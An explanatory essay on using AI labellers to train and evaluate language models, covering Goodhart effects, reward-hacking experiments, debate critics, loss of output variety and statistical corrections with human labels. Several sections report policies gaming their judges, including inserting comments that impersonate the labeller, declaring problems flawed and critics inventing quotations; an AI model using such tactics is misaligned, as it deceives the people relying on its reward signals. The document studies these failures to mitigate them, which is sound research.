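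For most matters of taste, it makes little difference whether people choose for themselves or a developer predicts their choice. Few people would claim a right to vote on which of two jokes a chatbot tells, and a developer who wants readers to laugh only needs to know what they find funny. Existing human feedback seldom has much authority either, since companies often hire annotators for their skill or their agreement with the company's own researchers. Coyne warns that a developer can appear to hand responsibility to annotators while keeping control of the result. A company that presented its own prediction of what people would choose as the public's choice would be doing much the same, with even less risk that anyone would disagree.

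## What training does with the labeller's errors

An AI labeller that predicts people's choices fairly well can still be a poor guide for training. When it grades a fixed set of responses, its mistakes affect only those responses. In training, the policy keeps writing new responses and learns from the ones that score highest. Some score high because they are good and others because the labeller overrated them, and training makes both kinds more common.

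*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, the responses that score highly are mostly good ones. Later, the policy writes responses unlike those the labeller learned from, and the scores become less reliable.

### Picking the best of a hundred

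Suppose responses differ in quality, q, and ornament, f, which are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. People care only about q, but the labeller scores each response as q + f. On randomly chosen pairs, this labeller picks the better response 75% of the time, about as often as good current labellers agree with people on open-ended comparisons.

The labeller now picks the best of 100 responses. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect labeller would raise quality by 2.5. This labeller's score, q + f, has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages about 3.5. Quality and ornament contribute equally to that score, so the chosen response gains only about 1.8 in quality, along with 1.8 in unwanted ornament.

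If people dislike ornament as much as they like quality, they value q − f. The gain from quality and the loss from ornament then cancel, so the expected gain is zero. A developer would probably notice this before training, because the labeller would agree with people only half the time.

Suppose people value q − ½f², so they mind ornament only when there is far too much or too little of it. The labeller's error is then harder to notice, because the labeller still agrees with them on about 74% of random pairs. The table shows the average gain over a randomly chosen response.

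| Responses to choose from | Gain in the labeller's score | Gain in value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | −0.12 |

When the labeller picks the best of 1,000 responses, people would be slightly better off with one chosen at random, even though the labeller's score is at its highest. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection many times instead of picking once from 1,000 responses, and each round starts from a policy that already writes more ornate responses than before.

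### Planted biases and wrong sums

With a real labeller, nobody can observe quality and error separately. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known error themselves. Much as in the example, they describe a labeller's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. One AI labeller scored each response normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. They trained the policy on the sum of the score and any bonus.

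The policy learned to exploit the planted bias in six of eight runs. The total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, depending on the run. It tended to begin sooner when the favoured feature already appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones, because training then encouraged the feature and good responses together. On a test of health questions, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

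This can happen without planted errors because labellers make enough of their own. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school arithmetic problems, using labellers that could not see the correct answers. With one labeller, the share of a policy's test answers that the labeller accepted rose from 69% to 90%, while the share that were correct went from 61% to 59%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the same policy's accuracy rose by about five percentage points.

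A larger labeller was harder to fool, but it also became less reliable during training, accepting 22% of the policy's wrong answers at first and 54% later. In one wrong answer it accepted, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The solution is clear and correct until the last line, which gives the total as 31 instead of 41.

A labeller's overall accuracy doesn't show how easily a policy can exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that they could predict which of a labeller's errors a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the policy already wrote each kind of bad response by how often the labeller accepted it. A bad response that the labeller always accepts does no harm if the policy never produces it. When they compared two labellers, policies exploited the more accurate one more often because it more readily accepted the kinds of junk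 the policies sometimes wrote.

The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote a prompt to raise an AI labeller's score. The labeller gave too much weight to certain keywords, so the program made every explanation open with standard text full of them. The paper also reports that the labeller matched human labels 80% of the time on the small set of examples used to tune its instructions, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

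### Training a model to be funny

These failures are easy to measure in arithmetic, but with jokes somebody has to read the results. An informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to write jokes that GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, would score higher.

The experimenters first asked GPT-4.1 only how funny each joke was, from 1 to 5, and Qwen kept repeating classic jokes. They then wrote a more detailed rubric that also rewarded originality, and the scores rose and the jokes became absurd. Qwen often added a "bonus joke" at the end, which seemed to raise GPT-4.1's scores. One joke with a tiny alien spaceship in its bonus got 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality, though the experimenters didn't find it that funny.

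They next asked for a single humour score that took originality into account. Scores rose again, to as high as 9 out of 10, and a joke about a timeshare in hell tied for first place. GPT-4.1 seemed to score jokes about people being scammed by the devil so highly that the experimenters retrained from an earlier version of the policy. According to a commenter, the last joke they presented begins with a cat and a laser pointer. The cat speaks and is fired, and the joke moves on to wizardry, a portal to a "Realm of Snacks", mice forming a union and an accidental LinkedIn message. Like Heilig's nonsense prose, it has many surprising details that don't form a coherent whole.

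Commenters tried to improve the labeller's ratings with better prompts. One told Claude 3.7 that it would see many jokes, some good and some bad, and had to be completely honest. Claude's rating of the last joke fell from 6 to 3, and its criticism was accurate. When someone else tried the same approach, Claude pointed out that the joke was disjointed but still gave it a 7. Another person tried many prompts on OpenAI's models, even telling them that non sequiturs aren't funny, but none reliably brought their ratings below 7 or 8.

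Stricter rules about structure didn't solve the problem either. One commenter required everything before the last sentence to be pure setup. OpenAI's o4-mini then wrote a joke about someone who builds a laboratory to study the ancestry of wheat and yeast, then realises that "I was looking for my family history in my sourdough starter". The commenter couldn't work out what this meant, but GPT-4o and Claude both rated it funnier than the most popular joke on a Reddit forum for clean jokes. Another suggestion was to average the scores of three different models. That would reduce errors peculiar to one labeller, but it wouldn't have helped with the sourdough joke, because at least two models overrated it.

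One experiment reversed the reward, so Qwen earned it for jokes that the labeller found unfunny. The top joke was about a dog who says "I'm not a dog person", and the person who ran the experiment found it funnier than the jokes in the original post. All these verdicts come from a handful of people. Still, the experiment shows that a labeller's sense of humour can shape a policy even when the instructions never ask for absurdity.

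Later developers have tried to block such habits in advance. The instructions for *jokegen2-1t-rl*, a joke-writing version of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, reward qualities such as specificity and compression. They also forbid explanations and signs of laughter, because the model would otherwise learn to add something like "lmao" to every joke. Such a ban works only against habits the developer has thought of.

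But training on AI scores can improve creative work. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) reports that a small model trained with an AI labeller reached "excellence rates" of 92% to 97% on three measures, ahead of much larger models such as GPT-4o. In Meta's study, the researchers strongly preferred the trained policy's stories to the untrained policy's. These gains are consistent with the best-of-100 example, since a flawed labeller can help at first and do harm later.

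### Adding a critic

A labeller might be harder to fool if another model pointed out the flaws in each response. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in August 2026 in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a policy comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the labeller. The labeller did not receive the correct answers, which the researchers used only to check what was happening.

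When the labeller judged the solutions on its own, the policy's reward kept rising while the correlation between the labeller's verdicts and the truth fell. Accuracy improved at first and then declined. The policy learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed and to insert comments that impersonated the labeller. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The labeller's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

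In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic that argued against each solution. The labeller read the solution and the criticism, then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training improved the policy in both roles.

With a critic, the labeller's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling.

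| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI labeller alone | 72.6% |
| AI labeller with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the AI labeller and the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the steadier accuracy more important than the higher peak, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

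The critic also learned to exploit the labeller's preference for length. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it received more reward for attacking them.

When the researchers weakened the labeller by removing its step-by-step reasoning and shortening its replies, the critic began to invent quotations and the labeller often accepted them. Letting the solver reply to the criticism almost made up for the weaker labeller. But Kenton and colleagues also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate raised accuracy while reward hacking got worse.

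The policy learned to exploit the labeller faster when the labeller compared two solutions, the usual way of collecting preferences, than when it judged one. Asking which solution was better seems to have encouraged the labeller to consider things other than correctness.

All of these problems have checkable answers, so the experiment doesn't settle whether debate would help with matters of taste. The labeller can check a critic's claim that a proof skips a step, but to assess a claim that a joke is laboured, it has to rely on the same sense of humour that made it a poor judge of jokes. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones in subjective fields. A critic might still help where a judgment of taste partly depends on something checkable, for instance by pointing out that the story about the cat has no punchline.

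### Reward models trained on people's choices

Human labels don't prevent reward hacking either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write stories, using a reward model that Fein and colleagues had trained on Reddit votes. The reward rose throughout, but the writing model's score on a separate creative-writing test peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

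A second experiment used rewards from a model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between counselling replies. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A reward model that scores replies one at a time can't detect this pattern, just as it can't detect repeated compliments.

Baldo and colleagues tried to correct the reward model by adding about 15,000 preference pairs to its original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred reply avoided the habits they had found. The policy then exploited mostly different habits. The original reward model chose the preferred reply in 78.5% of test pairs and the corrected one in 78.6%, so this test could not be used to detect that either was exploitable.

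AI feedback with a narrower task worked better. Every five training steps, a separate language model read a sample of responses and looked for habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. It wrote a penalty for each one it found, and an AI labeller checked every new response against the current list. With this method, stories scored 60.5 on the writing test at the end of training instead of 54.8, and the counselling replies also improved. AI models scored the counselling test, so that improvement may partly reflect the kind of counselling that AI models rate highly. But the reward model still judged overall quality, and the AI labeller only had to check for specific habits, a narrow task of the kind labellers are generally better at.

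### Why trained models write the same things

Training on human votes caused the spread of "galactic", which was a loss of variety as well as an exploited error. Preference training of any kind tends to reduce variety because, as *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, the reward does not depend on diversity. A policy gets as much reward for its hundredth story about a lighthouse keeper as for its first.

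Majority preferences add to the effect, as in the earlier example where a 70 to 30 split almost vanished. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that the same can happen to a choice between two words.

People's taste for the familiar may also contribute to a loss of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which annotators tended to favour the response to which an untuned language model assigned a higher probability, even when both were equally correct. A reward model that predicted these choices perfectly would still favour conventional writing. But the loss isn't inevitable, as the same paper reports that some models' output is more varied than the human text they are meant to match.

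Much of the narrowing can happen before anyone compares responses. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. They did this after each stage of training for two versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from every stage. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the original model's variety.

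| Stage | Reasoning version | Direct-answer version |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62% | −38% |
| Training on preference pairs | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

The reasoning version learned from examples written by only two AI models, while the other version's examples came from a broader range of sources. For both, the largest loss came from copying examples, which involved no labeller. A GPT model judged some of the preference pairs, so AI labels may have contributed to the 23% loss from that stage, but Karouzos and colleagues didn't compare AI labels with human ones. The reinforcement learning used checkable rewards, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of an AI labeller's scores.

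For stories, the effective number of distinct responses among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. An AI evaluator still preferred the fully trained models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. Some of the lost variety was therefore probably bad writing, though an AI evaluator may underestimate what else was lost.

Other studies disagree about which stage of training reduces variety most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes one study that attributes the loss to preference training and finds that fine-tuning on examples preserves variety. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Each stage's effect probably depends on the data used in it, as Karouzos and colleagues argue.

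AI labels could narrow a policy further if labellers overrate familiar AI prose. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI labeller and human raters scored stories by people and by AI without knowing who had written them. The labeller gave every AI story full marks for originality and several other qualities, and its scores differed significantly from people's on all 11 qualities tested. If a conventional AI story already gets full marks for originality, that part of the score can't reward a policy more for writing a stranger one.

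But an AI labeller may still recognise novelty when asked to score it, even if its overall scores favour familiar writing. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) tested whether an AI labeller's novelty scores could predict which of two AI-written texts experts would prefer. With each extra point of novelty, the odds that experts preferred a text rose by 88%.

Researchers could separate the effect of AI labels from that of preference training in general by training one copy of a policy on AI labels and another on human labels for the same pairs, then comparing how varied their writing is. None of these studies did this, which makes it hard to say how much more AI labels reduce variety than human labels would.

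An AI labeller used by many developers could also make different companies' models more alike. Companies use different groups of human annotators, each with its own tastes, but a shared AI labeller would push every policy towards the same preferences. This might contribute to similarities like those in *Artificial Hivemind*, where different models kept comparing time to a river. However, the models also learned from much of the same text, which could explain the shared metaphor on its own.

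## Correcting AI labels with human ones

At Lambert's prices, a human label costs at least a hundred times as much as an AI label, so a developer can usually afford human labels for only a small share of the pairs. The developer could have people label the pairs where human labels would help most, train the AI labeller on people's choices, or use a human-labelled sample to measure how far off the AI labels are on average.

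### Sending selected pairs to people

In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues collected both human and AI labels for the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref. They trained a model to predict how good a reward model would be based on which pairs had human labels and which had AI labels, then searched for the mixture with the best prediction. The chosen mixtures produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

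In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) start with AI labels for every pair. They use a reward model to find the pairs that the AI has probably mislabelled, and ask people to label those.

Disagreement among AI labellers is a simpler sign that a label may be wrong. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, kept only the pairs on which three AI labellers all agreed. Four people checked 50 of the kept pairs and 50 of the discarded ones. Where they reached a consensus, the AI labels matched it on 77.4% of the kept pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones. But these percentages seem to rest on only 31 and 19 pairs, so the difference could be due to chance.

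The people also agreed with each other less often on the split pairs, which makes a single human label less reliable there. Whether such a label is still worth buying depends on how much it teaches the reward model. Liu and colleagues give a formula for this in their statistical survey. If the responses differ in only one feature, it becomes

information = p(1 − p) × d²

where p is the probability that a person chooses the first response and d is the size of the difference. The term p(1 − p) is 0.25 when people are evenly split and about 0.05 when 95% of them agree, so a label on an evenly split pair can teach about five times as much. But the difference between the responses matters too. People may split evenly over two nearly identical haiku, and their choices will teach the reward model almost nothing. If they split over a plain haiku and an ornate one, their choices help to show how much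 readers value ornament.

Some methods in the survey also select which annotators to ask, favouring those whose choices follow the shared ranking most closely. For matters of taste, this could exclude people with unusual preferences, as the selection of annotators for the image reward model HPSv3 probably did.

Sending people only the pairs that AI labellers are uncertain about also misses confident mistakes. If three AI labellers all prefer the same nonsense prose, their agreement is treated as certainty, and no person checks the pair. A developer can find such mistakes only by having people also label some pairs chosen at random or for a reason other than uncertainty.

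### Training the labeller on people's choices

A developer can give an AI labeller human judgments without retraining it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave AI labellers the guidelines written for its human annotators, along with up to eight examples from a carefully checked set. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle sensitive information, compares this approach with training. For each training prompt, two to six people judged a pair of responses and explained what each had leaked or left out. One version of the labeller is given these notes when it scores new responses to the same prompt. The other is trained on all the notes and then scores responses without them, so it can also score responses to prompts that nobody has annotated.

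Singh, Xu and colleagues note in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026) that developers often prefer labellers trained for the task to prompted ones, because the trained ones do better at smaller sizes and resist common biases. Training on readers' votes had a similar benefit for *New Yorker* captions.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a labeller called Scientific Judge on the preferences of researchers. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact, and they treat citations as the research community's judgment. They made 696,758 pairs of papers from 2.1 million preprints. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had far more citations. The labeller reads both titles and abstracts, reasons about them and picks a paper. During training, it received a reward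 of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

The table shows the accuracy of a version built on Qwen3-30B.

| Pairs compared | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the training period, by citations | 66.3% | 80.6% |
| Papers from 2025, by citations | 71.6% | 78.2% |
| Conference submissions, by peer-review scores | 76.8% | 87.7% |
| Biology papers | 45.0% | 71.2% |

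On papers from the training period, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 72.7%. Both were leading models when the paper appeared in March 2026.

An answer counted as correct only if the labeller picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Part of the improvement therefore came from learning to ignore the order. The smallest model rose from 7.0% to 72.1%, and its initial score, well below chance, suggests that it had often chosen by position.

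The peer-review result is the best evidence that the labeller learned more than citation habits, because reviewers score a paper before most researchers can cite it. The labeller's taste also transferred better between fields than taste in jokes did between audiences. Seven of eight models trained only on computer science also improved on mathematics.

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of Scientific Judge, with 4 billion parameters, as a reward model. The policy reads the title and abstract of a paper and proposes follow-up ideas. The reward model compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

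To test the result, three leading AI models voted on which ideas had more potential, and they preferred the larger trained policy's ideas to the untrained policy's 81.5% of the time. When the researchers used the same small labeller without training it on citations, the resulting policy still won 73.0% of its comparisons. An ordinary AI labeller therefore produced nearly three-quarters of the gain over an even split, and the citation data added the rest. Because only AI models voted and nobody carried out the ideas, the experiment can't show whether researchers would find them worth pursuing.

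Citations also miss much of what scientists mean by taste. Researchers cite papers they admire, but also papers whose datasets they used or whose claims they want to refute. In one example, Scientific Judge correctly picked a paper about a training algorithm over one about synthetic data, after considering their topics, publication dates and "citation momentum". Those are sensible grounds for predicting citations, but they reveal little about whether an idea is elegant or original. An elegant result on a neglected problem may get fewer citations than a routine one on a popular problem in the same field.

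Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first. They also suggest that scientific taste may include recognising distinctive ideas and workable experiments. A policy trained on citations may learn to propose popular topics instead, and researchers who followed its advice would make those topics even more popular.

### Correcting an average

Human labels can also correct an AI labeller's average without changing the labeller. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer an ornate version of a text to a plain one. An AI labeller compares 10,000 pairs and prefers the ornate version in 70% of them. People and the AI then both label another 500 pairs, drawn at random from the same source. People prefer the ornate version in 58% of these, and the AI again prefers it in 70%. The corrected estimate is

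AI average on the 10,000 pairs + average of (human label − AI label) on the 500 pairs

which is 70% + (58% − 70%) = 58%.

The AI labels help when the 500 pairs are unrepresentative, although in this example the human labels alone gave the same answer. If the AI had preferred the ornate version in 73% of those pairs, the pairs would probably have been slightly more favourable to ornate writing than usual. The formula would then lower the estimate to 55%.

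Suppose that people and the AI agree on 80% of pairs. The precision of the estimate depends on how much each quantity varies from pair to pair. With a preference for the ornate version counted as 1 and a preference for the plain one as 0, the variances are:

- human label: 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244
- AI label: 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.210
- human label minus AI label: 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.186

The variance of the corrected estimate is 0.186/500 + 0.210/10,000, or about 0.00039. An estimate from about 620 human labels alone would be equally precise, because 0.244/620 is also about 0.00039. The 10,000 AI labels therefore improve precision only as much as about 120 more human labels would.

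The gain is small because the developer still has to estimate the gap between people and the AI from 500 pairs, and that gap varies almost as much as people's choices do. Even with unlimited AI labels, the estimate would be only as precise as one from about 656 human labels. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts the weight given to the AI labels. The best weight here is about 0.6, which makes the estimate as precise as one from about 750 human labels.

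The correction is still worth making because the uncorrected AI average is misleading. With 10,000 labels, its margin of sampling error is less than one percentage point, but it is off by 12 points. However, the formula corrects only the average. The AI still disagrees with people on about a fifth of the 10,000 pairs, and the calculation doesn't show which ones.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the labeller's error rates instead. In the example, the AI prefers the ornate version in 93% of the pairs where people do, and in 38% of the pairs where people prefer the plain one. If p is the share of pairs in which people prefer the ornate version, then

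0.70 = 0.93p + 0.38(1 − p)

and p again comes to 58%. An extension of the method allows these rates to differ between kinds of output, which would help if a labeller overrated ornament in emails but not in poems.

### How many human labels an AI labeller can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when an AI labeller evaluates a model at least as accurate as the labeller, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

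An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly, and so does the labeller that marks it. At best, the labeller's mistakes fall on different questions from the model's. The labeller then catches every wrong answer, but it also marks an equal number of correct answers as wrong, so half of its objections are mistaken. With unlimited AI labels and the best weighting, the share of human labels still needed is

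1 − ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the AI's marks and the true ones. Here ρ² is 0.44, so the labeller saves 44% of the human labels. As both error rates approach zero, the saving approaches one half. In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found that the savings were smaller than the theoretical limit.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much AI labels reduce the need for human ones on matters of taste. If each style wins half the time and the AI labeller agrees with people on 75% of pairs, about as often as good labellers do on open-ended comparisons, the correlation is 0.5. A developer would still need at least three-quarters as many human labels as without the AI.

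A labeller that is much more accurate than the model it evaluates can save more human labels. But developers most want help evaluating their newest models, which may be better than any available labeller.

### Training on corrected labels

A corrected average is enough for comparing two styles, but training uses individual labels. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, which Liu and colleagues cite in their survey, adapt the correction to training. One of their methods modifies direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the policy fits the labels. The corrected loss is

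loss on AI-labelled pairs − weighted average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label) on human-labelled pairs

This correction has the same form as the one for ornate writing, which Xia and colleagues trace to survey statistics from the 1970s. The weights adjust for the fact that the human-labelled responses may come from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. A human-labelled pair gets more weight if similar responses are common among the AI-labelled pairs.

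Xia and colleagues prove that this method can approach the best policy for human preferences, under several assumptions:

- Both sets of prompts come from the same source, and the human-labelled comparisons are independent of each other.
- Any response that could appear among the AI-labelled pairs could also appear among the human-labelled ones, and the weights are not too extreme.
- Human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the policy is flexible enough to represent the underlying reward.
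- The policy is not so flexible that it fits accidents in the data.

People and the AI may continue to disagree at a constant rate. Under some further technical conditions, the remaining error has three parts, which are proportional to

√(1/N), √(ν/n) and √ν × (error in the weights)

where N is the number of AI labels, n the number of human labels and ν the rate of disagreement. Halving the disagreement reduces the middle part as much as doubling the number of human labels would. Using more AI labels reduces only the part with N.

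A second method doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, but it requires human-labelled data that covers every response any policy under consideration might produce. This condition is hard to meet in creative work. If people labelled only conventional jokes, their labels couldn't correct the AI's label for an absurd joke that the policy later produced. Both methods also treat the human labels as correct. If a company chose annotators who agreed with its researchers, the correction would move the policy towards the researchers' preferences.

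The researchers tested the corrected loss with labellers they had deliberately biased. The labeller for film reviews favoured the response listed first, the one for summaries favoured longer ones, and the one for dialogue favoured text it was likely to write itself. By default, one-fifth of the pairs had reliable labels. The table shows how often an evaluator preferred the policy's response to a comparison text.

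| Task | Uncorrected mixture of labels | Corrected | Reliable labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed about 30% to 55% of the gap, but the "reliable" labels came from AI models, not people. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for summaries and dialogue, and a sentiment model supplied them for film reviews. The same models judged the results in the table. When a GPT model judged the summaries and dialogue instead, the correction still helped, but slightly less. The experiment shows that the method can recover one AI model's preferences from another's biased labels. Xia and colleagues didn't test whether it works despite disagreement among people, which is usually far greater than the variation in a single model's repeated answers.

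### How Netflix keeps people in charge of the criteria

All these methods assume that the developer already knows what people should be judging. At Netflix, people also continue to revise what should be judged. The company's system uses AI labellers to check one-sentence explanations of its recommendations, such as a remark that a new holiday romance resembles one the viewer has watched. Netflix described the system on its technology blog in October 2026, and *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides the details.

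The system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week during testing, far too many for people to read. Netflix's writing experts decide what makes an explanation acceptable, write the guidelines and invent difficult examples. Trained raters apply the guidelines and give a reason whenever they reject an explanation. Netflix began its online tests with about 900 human-labelled explanations.

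Netflix uses a separate AI labeller for each of three essential criteria, which it keeps confidential. Another model compares each labeller's verdicts with people's and rewrites the rubric to reduce the differences, much as Li and colleagues revised rubrics until they favoured experts' writing. It also revises the rubric when the labeller and the human rater reject an explanation for different reasons. The labeller's reason matters because the model that writes the explanations uses it to correct them. For one criterion, revisions based only on the verdicts made the labeller worse every time, while revisions that also considered the reasons improved it.

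If an explanation fails any of the criteria, the writing model gets up to three more attempts. If it still fails, Netflix shows no explanation, reasoning that a lost opportunity is better than a bad explanation that damages trust.

Each week, at least three people review each of about 300 explanations, including some that the AI rejected. Netflix compares the labeller and each rater with the majority verdict. On every measure, such as the share of bad explanations rejected, the labeller must satisfy

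labeller's score ≥ average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

If three raters score 94%, 92% and 90%, the labeller must score at least 88%, but if they score 90%, 80% and 70%, it needs only 60%. Kong and colleagues designed the rule this way to avoid penalising the labeller for cases that people also find hard. But this also makes the check easiest to pass where people disagree most, as they often do about taste.

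If the labeller falls below the limit, the system revises the rubric, but a person must approve the new version before Netflix uses it. Netflix also keeps the old version so it can switch back. The labeller never fell below the limit during a five-week test, so Netflix hasn't yet had to use this procedure on the live service.

In that test of tens of millions of members, explanations increased viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2% and the share of visits that led to watching something by 0.3%. The comparison group received no explanations, so these figures don't measure how much the AI labellers contributed.

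The weekly reviews also found problems that the agreement scores had missed. Some explanations met every essential criterion but were confusing. Others compared stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural contexts. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese account of the blog post, some explanations satisfied a criterion with a single empty adjective, such as "exciting". When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts rewrite the guidelines for both the human raters and the AI labellers.
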